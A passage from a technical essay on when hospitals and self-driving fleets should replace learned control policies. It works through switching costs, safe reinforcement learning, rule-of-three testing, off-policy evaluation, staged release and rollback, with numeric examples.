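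$$n\,(V^{\text{new}} - V^{\text{old}}) > C$$

If approval, testing and training are judged equivalent to losing 400 steps on target, and the candidate policy gains half a step per patient, the hospital must treat more than 800 patients before the switch produces a net gain. At 250 patients a year, that takes over three years. Annual replacements would then lose more than they gained, unless each one brought a much larger improvement. A correction for a dangerous fault shouldn't have to pass this test, because a hospital can't accept serious harm to patients in order to postpone paperwork.

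Ma and colleagues also give a more detailed cost formula that separates learning unfamiliar work from rearranging familiar work. Suppose the actions fall into two groups, norepinephrine and vasopressin, and in some state the old policy chooses norepinephrine 90% of the time and the new one 60%. The learning part is the share that moves between groups, $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. The rearrangement part is the share that stays within its group, $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$. If the weights are 5 for learning and 1 for rearrangement, the cost in that state is $5 \times 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2$.

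The second part is close to 1 even when the new policy is almost identical to the old one, so it penalizes every change by about the same amount. That may be realistic if a committee repeats its full review for each one.

The team tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten runs for each case. When the old policy was poor, the program recommended switching in 80% to 100% of runs. When the old policy was already the best available, it recommended switching in none of the runs on two robots and in 20% on the third. When the team ran both policies in the simulator to check the recommendations, they were right in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the robot and the old policy. On a simulated road junction with traffic lights, the recommendations were right every time.

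However, the old policies in these tests were either very poor or already optimal, which makes it fairly easy to decide whether to replace them. A hospital is more likely to compare a good policy with one that seems slightly better, and the tests don't show how often the method would be right in that case.

An owner may also have several candidate policies. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides limited practice among them to find the one that performs best after further training. The candidates improve at different rates, so the one that performs best early on may not be the best in the end. This method suits robots better than patients, because trying each candidate means deploying it.

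### Few replacements and few safety violations

A learning algorithm can stay within its safety limits and still replace its policy constantly. Each of the closest published results guarantees only part of what a hospital would want.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that guarantees, with high probability, that no policy used during learning exceeds a limit on average cost. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ and, like DOPE+, it needs a policy known to be strictly safe. If such a policy exists but is unknown, another algorithm by the same team keeps the total violation below a fixed bound, however long learning continues. None of these guarantees limits how often the policy is replaced. DOPE+ computes a policy before every trajectory, so it could replace the policy almost a million times in the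 example.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) comes closer by updating in batches whose size doubles. If small violations are acceptable, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with a violation of at most $\varepsilon$, after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. If the final policy must have no violation, it needs about

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

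where $\zeta$ measures how much room the cost limit leaves. With $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ both at 0.5, the example needs 2 million trajectories for the looser guarantee and 800 million for the stricter one. The stricter guarantee also covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, not the policies it runs while learning.

Offline methods such as OGSRL offer another partial answer, since they install a single policy and, under strong assumptions, guarantee its average safety cost.

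Combining safe learning with a doubling rule looks feasible. A program could run DOPE+ in the background and deploy its latest policy only when the number of visits to some combination had doubled. If the task didn't change, a policy that met the average limit when the program chose it would still meet it later, so waiting would not make it unsafe. In the example, the doubling rule would allow at most 55,000 replacements instead of almost a million, which is still far too many to approve separately. The regret proof would also need new work, because the program would be using older estimates.

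APEVE would be harder to make safe because it needs to visit every state that its candidate policies can reach, and a safe program has to avoid some of those states. Restricting it to policies already known to be safe would remove that danger, but it might then never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is also safe.

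## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

Each replacement needs evidence that the new policy is safe. Trial results describe the policy that treated the patients, so a hospital that changes its policy has to collect most of that evidence again. A safety limit therefore creates a switching cost even when no regulator asks for a review.

### How many patients a test takes

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moved low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks from monitored beds to ordinary ones. After six months and 100 patients, nobody had suffered a cardiac arrest, but that doesn't mean the risk was zero. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ patients in a row escape harm is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

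$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a new policy harms none of the first n patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the risk of harm is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. With 100 patients, the limit is 3%. Showing that a dosing policy harms fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients, with no harm to any of them. A service with 10,000 patients a year can complete about three such tests in that time.

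A policy that is safe enough can still easily fail the test. If it harms 1 patient in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of treating 3,000 patients without harming any. Allowing one harmed patient requires a test of about 4,700 patients and raises the chance of passing to only 31%.

The rule also works only for harms that are rare even without the treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in such a group, so they added a comparison group.

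Septic shock is an extreme case because death is so common. A randomised trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 40% to 42%. Testing one candidate policy this way would take nearly two years of the service's patients.

### The same arithmetic on the road

The United States had about 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

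However, many software versions drove those miles. Waymo pools them because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and it considers even the total too small for a significant result on deaths. Quartz (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles up to March, so the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, one version would have to run unchanged for about 16 months to cover 273 million miles. The required distance also grows as human drivers improve. At the rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, it is 303 million miles.

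A national average is a poor standard for judging self-driving cars because crash rates vary by city. Human drivers have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and Waymo advises comparing its cars only with local drivers. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes is not evidence of how safely its cars drive in the freeway construction zones where they entered closed lanes.

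Less severe crashes happen more often, so counting them shows sooner whether a new version is worse. Waymo's cars have 0.29 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would average nine such crashes over 31 million miles, or about two months of driving, and a version twice as bad would average 18. An alarm set at 15 crashes would detect the worse version 79% of the time and would go off 4% of the time if the crash rate hadn't changed. But it would have missed the school-bus fault, which caused no known collisions.

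Waymo evaluates each release before deployment and later uses road data to check its evaluation process. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests cover mistakes that people make, but may miss those that only the software would make.

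### When old evidence still counts

Suppose a candidate infusion policy differs from the old one only for patients with a blood pressure of 55 to 64 mmHg on a dose of 0.1. Patients who never reach that state get the same doses under both policies, so their old records remain valid evidence. The new policy needs testing only on patients who do reach it. This shortcut is much less useful for neural network policies, because retraining a network can change its output in every state.

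For driving software, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) recommends analysing how each update could affect safety and repeating tests in simulation and in chosen scenarios. The analysis has to cover the update's effects on the whole system, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a method for giving old evidence partial weight. Bayesian methods normally start from one exact prior belief about the failure rate, but this one considers every prior that fits a few stated assumptions and reports the lowest confidence any of them gives.

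In one example, a car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. The starting assumptions are 80% confidence that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The tests are meant to support the claim that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, confidence in this claim is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds little, because it can't prove that summer is no worse.

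*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2022) leaves software updates to future work, but it mentions earlier research that treats the replacement of an old system in a similar way. The 90% confidence is hard to justify for a retrained policy. Weather and traffic statistics can support a claim that driving is easier in summer, but an engineer has no such simple evidence that a retrained policy is no worse than the old one.

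### Estimating a candidate from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records from one policy to estimate how another would perform. Its simplest form is importance sampling, the basis of the AI Clinician's score. Each record's reward $r_i$ gets a weight $\rho_i$:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\, r_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the candidate and $\mu$ is the doctors' policy. Suppose doctors raised the dose for 25 of 100 similar patients and held it for 75. The pressure reached the target in 20 of the 25 and in 30 of the 75. A candidate that raises the dose 75% of the time gives the first group a weight of $0.75/0.25 = 3$ and the second a weight of $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. Its estimated success rate is

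$$\frac{20 \times 3 + 30 \times \tfrac13}{100} = 70\%$$

compared with 50% for the doctors.

With several decisions, the weights multiply. Yin and colleagues work out the variance for a case like this one, in which doctors take an action with probability $q$ and the candidate takes it with probability $1-q$:

$$\text{Var}(\rho_{1:H}) = A^H - 1, \qquad A = \frac{q^3 + (1-q)^3}{q(1-q)}$$

If $q$ is 0.25, $A$ is 2.33, and the variance of the weights is 1.3 for one decision and 4.2 million for 18. With 18 decisions, reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 420 million records, even if every patient had the same outcome. Most patients get a weight close to zero, so the estimate depends on the few whose doctors happened to agree with the candidate policy repeatedly.

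A partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, but the later rewards still have enormous weights. Marginalised importance sampling avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies reach each state:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\hat d_t^{\,\pi}(s_t^i)}{\hat d_t^{\,\mu}(s_t^i)}\; \hat r_t^{\,\pi}(s_t^i)$$

In this formula, $\hat d_t$ is the estimated share of patients in a state at step $t$, and $\hat r_t^{\,\pi}$ is the average reward the candidate would receive there. If 10% of the doctors' patients are at 58 mmHg at step 9, and the candidate would bring only 5% of patients to that pressure, each of those records gets a weight of 0.5, whatever the previous eight doses were.

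Yin and colleagues show that the squared error of this method grows like $H^3\tau_s\tau_a/n$, where $\tau_s$ and $\tau_a$ are the largest ratios between the two policies' state frequencies and action probabilities. A model-based estimator, which learns the transition probabilities and calculates the candidate's value from them, reduces $H^3$ to $H^2$. With $n = 10{,}000$ records, $H = 18$ steps, $\tau_s = 2$ and $\tau_a = 3$, the typical error is about 1.9 steps on target for the first method and 0.44 for the model-based estimator, ignoring constants. For small tables of states and actions, no unbiased method can have a lower error than the model-based estimator as the number of records grows.

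Both methods need less data because they pool patients who reach the same state by different routes, but this works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the state records a blood pressure of 58 mmHg but not how fast it is falling, and the rate of fall affects the outcome, the estimate has a bias that more records can't remove. The doctors must also have sometimes chosen the treatments that the candidate policy would choose.

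All of these methods can give misleading results when the reasons for treatment are unrecorded. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe how insulin can appear to cause heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it in later stages of diabetes, when the risk is already higher.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 intensive care studies published up to 2019. Many estimated lower mortality from simulated treatment, and one predicted that mortality would fall from 31% to 24.7% if doctors kept glucose in the recommended range. None of the 21 tested its policy prospectively on patients.

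### Replacing only when the estimate is good enough

High-confidence policy improvement turns an estimate into a rule for replacement. The hospital installs the candidate only if a pessimistic estimate of its reward beats the old policy and a pessimistic estimate of its safety cost stays within the limit:

$$\hat J_r - 1.645\,\text{SE}_r > J_r(\pi_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J_c + 1.645\,\text{SE}_c \le d$$

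SE is the standard error, and the factor 1.645 gives about 95% confidence for each condition. Suppose the old policy keeps patients on target for 11 steps and the candidate's estimate is 12. With 10,000 records and a standard error of 0.44, the pessimistic estimate is 11.3, so the candidate passes the reward test. With 2,500 records, the standard error doubles and the pessimistic estimate falls to 10.6, so the hospital keeps the old policy.

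A program can estimate the standard error by repeatedly resampling whole patient trajectories from the records, with replacement, and rerunning the evaluation on each sample. But the standard error measures only chance variation. If the records are biased, a harmful policy can satisfy the rule even when the standard error is small.

Wachi and colleagues continue testing after deployment, when they adjust the reward and safety cost they request from the policy. They predict the result of each new request from earlier trials, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth curve with a margin of error. Each trial gives evidence about similar settings, so small policy changes need less testing. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result, which is much more plausible for a robot than for a patient.

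### Running beside the doctor or driver

In silent running, or shadow mode, the new policy receives live data and records what it would do while a doctor, a driver or the old policy stays in control. This can reveal missing data, slow responses and forbidden actions without putting anyone at risk. Jia and colleagues' first sepsis policy recommended its largest dose jump for 35% of patients, so a silent run on ten similar patients would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem.

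Silent running is therefore an easy way to test limits on actions. If the candidate never recommends more than the maximum dose in 3,000 patients, the rule of three again gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the share of patients for whom it would, at least for states that arise under the doctors' care.

Silent comparison is a weak test of outcomes. If the candidate policy recommends a dose of 0.4 and the doctor gives 0.2, nobody sees how the patient would have responded to 0.4. Four hours later, the candidate makes its next recommendation from a state that the doctor's dose produced, so it is never tested on the consequences of its own decisions. A driving policy that brakes slightly late can look good in every silent comparison because the human driver keeps restoring a safe distance.

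### Releasing in stages

After silent running, a hospital can use the candidate policy to treat a few patients, and then more if nothing goes wrong. The table shows what harm rates each stage can rule out, and how often policies with different harm rates would get that far without harming anyone.

| Patients treated without harm | Harm rate ruled out | Policy harming 5% | Policy harming 1% | Policy harming 0.2% |
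|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 8% | 61% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | Below 0.1% | 5% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 0.2% |

The early stages catch only serious faults, but those would do the most damage in a full release. Randomly assigning patients to the old and new policies during these stages keeps the comparison fair even if the mix of patients changes. Staff should watch both groups equally closely. Hammad and colleagues warn that closer observation of one group can make its treatment look more harmful, simply because staff detect more of the problems.

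During a staged release, several versions run at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a fleet operator must then check that the versions interact safely. Two cars with different rules for giving way could each wait for the other at a junction, even if cars running the same version interact without trouble.

A stopping rule sets the acceptable number of harms before the trial starts. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938* describes one for a trial in which thirty people would each take a probiotic for 56 days. The researchers would pause the trial for a safety review if they counted 29 cases of fever or 3 of sepsis. They also set lower limits for earlier reviews, after every ten participants.

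Such a rule is poor at detecting rare harms. The researchers assumed a normal rate of 2 sepsis cases per 10,000 days, or about 0.34 expected cases in the whole group. If the probiotic made sepsis five times as common, the group would have only a 24% chance of reaching three cases.

The plan must also state the number of reviews. If a team tests for a difference at five equally spaced reviews and uses a 5% threshold each time, its chance of finding a difference when none exists rises to about 14%.

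### When many candidates take the test

A learning program can easily produce more candidates than a hospital can test. If 20 candidates are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The 5% figure applies to a policy with a harm rate right at the limit of 1 in 1,000. A policy with three times that rate would pass the 3,000-patient test only about once in 8,000 attempts, so an unsafe policy that passes is likely to exceed the limit only slightly.

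To keep the total risk at 5%, the hospital can allow each of the 20 candidates a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. Each test then needs about 6,000 patients instead of 3,000. Testing all 20 would take 120,000 patients, or 12 years at 10,000 a year.

The same problem arises if the candidates come one at a time and nobody knows how many there will be. The hospital could allow candidate $k$ an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, which adds up to at most 5% however long the program runs. The first candidate would need about 3,700 patients and the twentieth about 9,000. A hospital that replaces its policy often therefore needs more patients to justify each later replacement.

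Comparing the candidates on records or in a simulator and testing only the best one on new patients requires far fewer new patients than testing them all. But the winner's score needs a correction too. If 20 equally good candidates have independent errors of 0.44 steps, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.8 steps better than it is. The hospital should therefore choose the winner on one set of records and estimate its value on another.

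### Going back to a tested policy

Expensive tests are a reason to replace policies less often, but doing so can leave a faulty policy in use for longer. Suppose a new policy harms two more patients per 1,000 than the old one. If a hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year keeps using the new policy for nine months, until the next scheduled release, it will harm 15 more patients than the old policy would have.

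The hospital can return to the previous policy without waiting, because that policy has already passed its test. A committee can approve the return in advance, along with the number of harms that triggers it and the person responsible for ordering it. A cap on replacements can then apply only to untested policies.

Returning to the old policy also requires less evidence than adopting the new one, because a false alarm only returns patients to a policy that was acceptable before. Among 3,000 patients, a new policy at the acceptable limit of 1 harmed patient in 1,000 would harm three on average, and one at three times the limit would harm nine. Reverting at the sixth harmed patient would catch the worse policy 88% of the time and withdraw the one at the limit 8% of the time.

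An old policy's approval can go out of date. If the hospital has changed its pumps or now admits sicker patients, the policy may no longer behave as it did in the earlier trial. Returning to the old version can also bring back a fault that the new one fixed. Sometimes no earlier version is known to be safe, and the operator then has to restrict the service, as Waymo did when it stopped freeway trips.

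Switching back to the old policy can suddenly change the dose for patients in the middle of treatment. The approved procedure should therefore keep the cap on dose changes in force during the switch and let a doctor take control if a patient becomes unstable.
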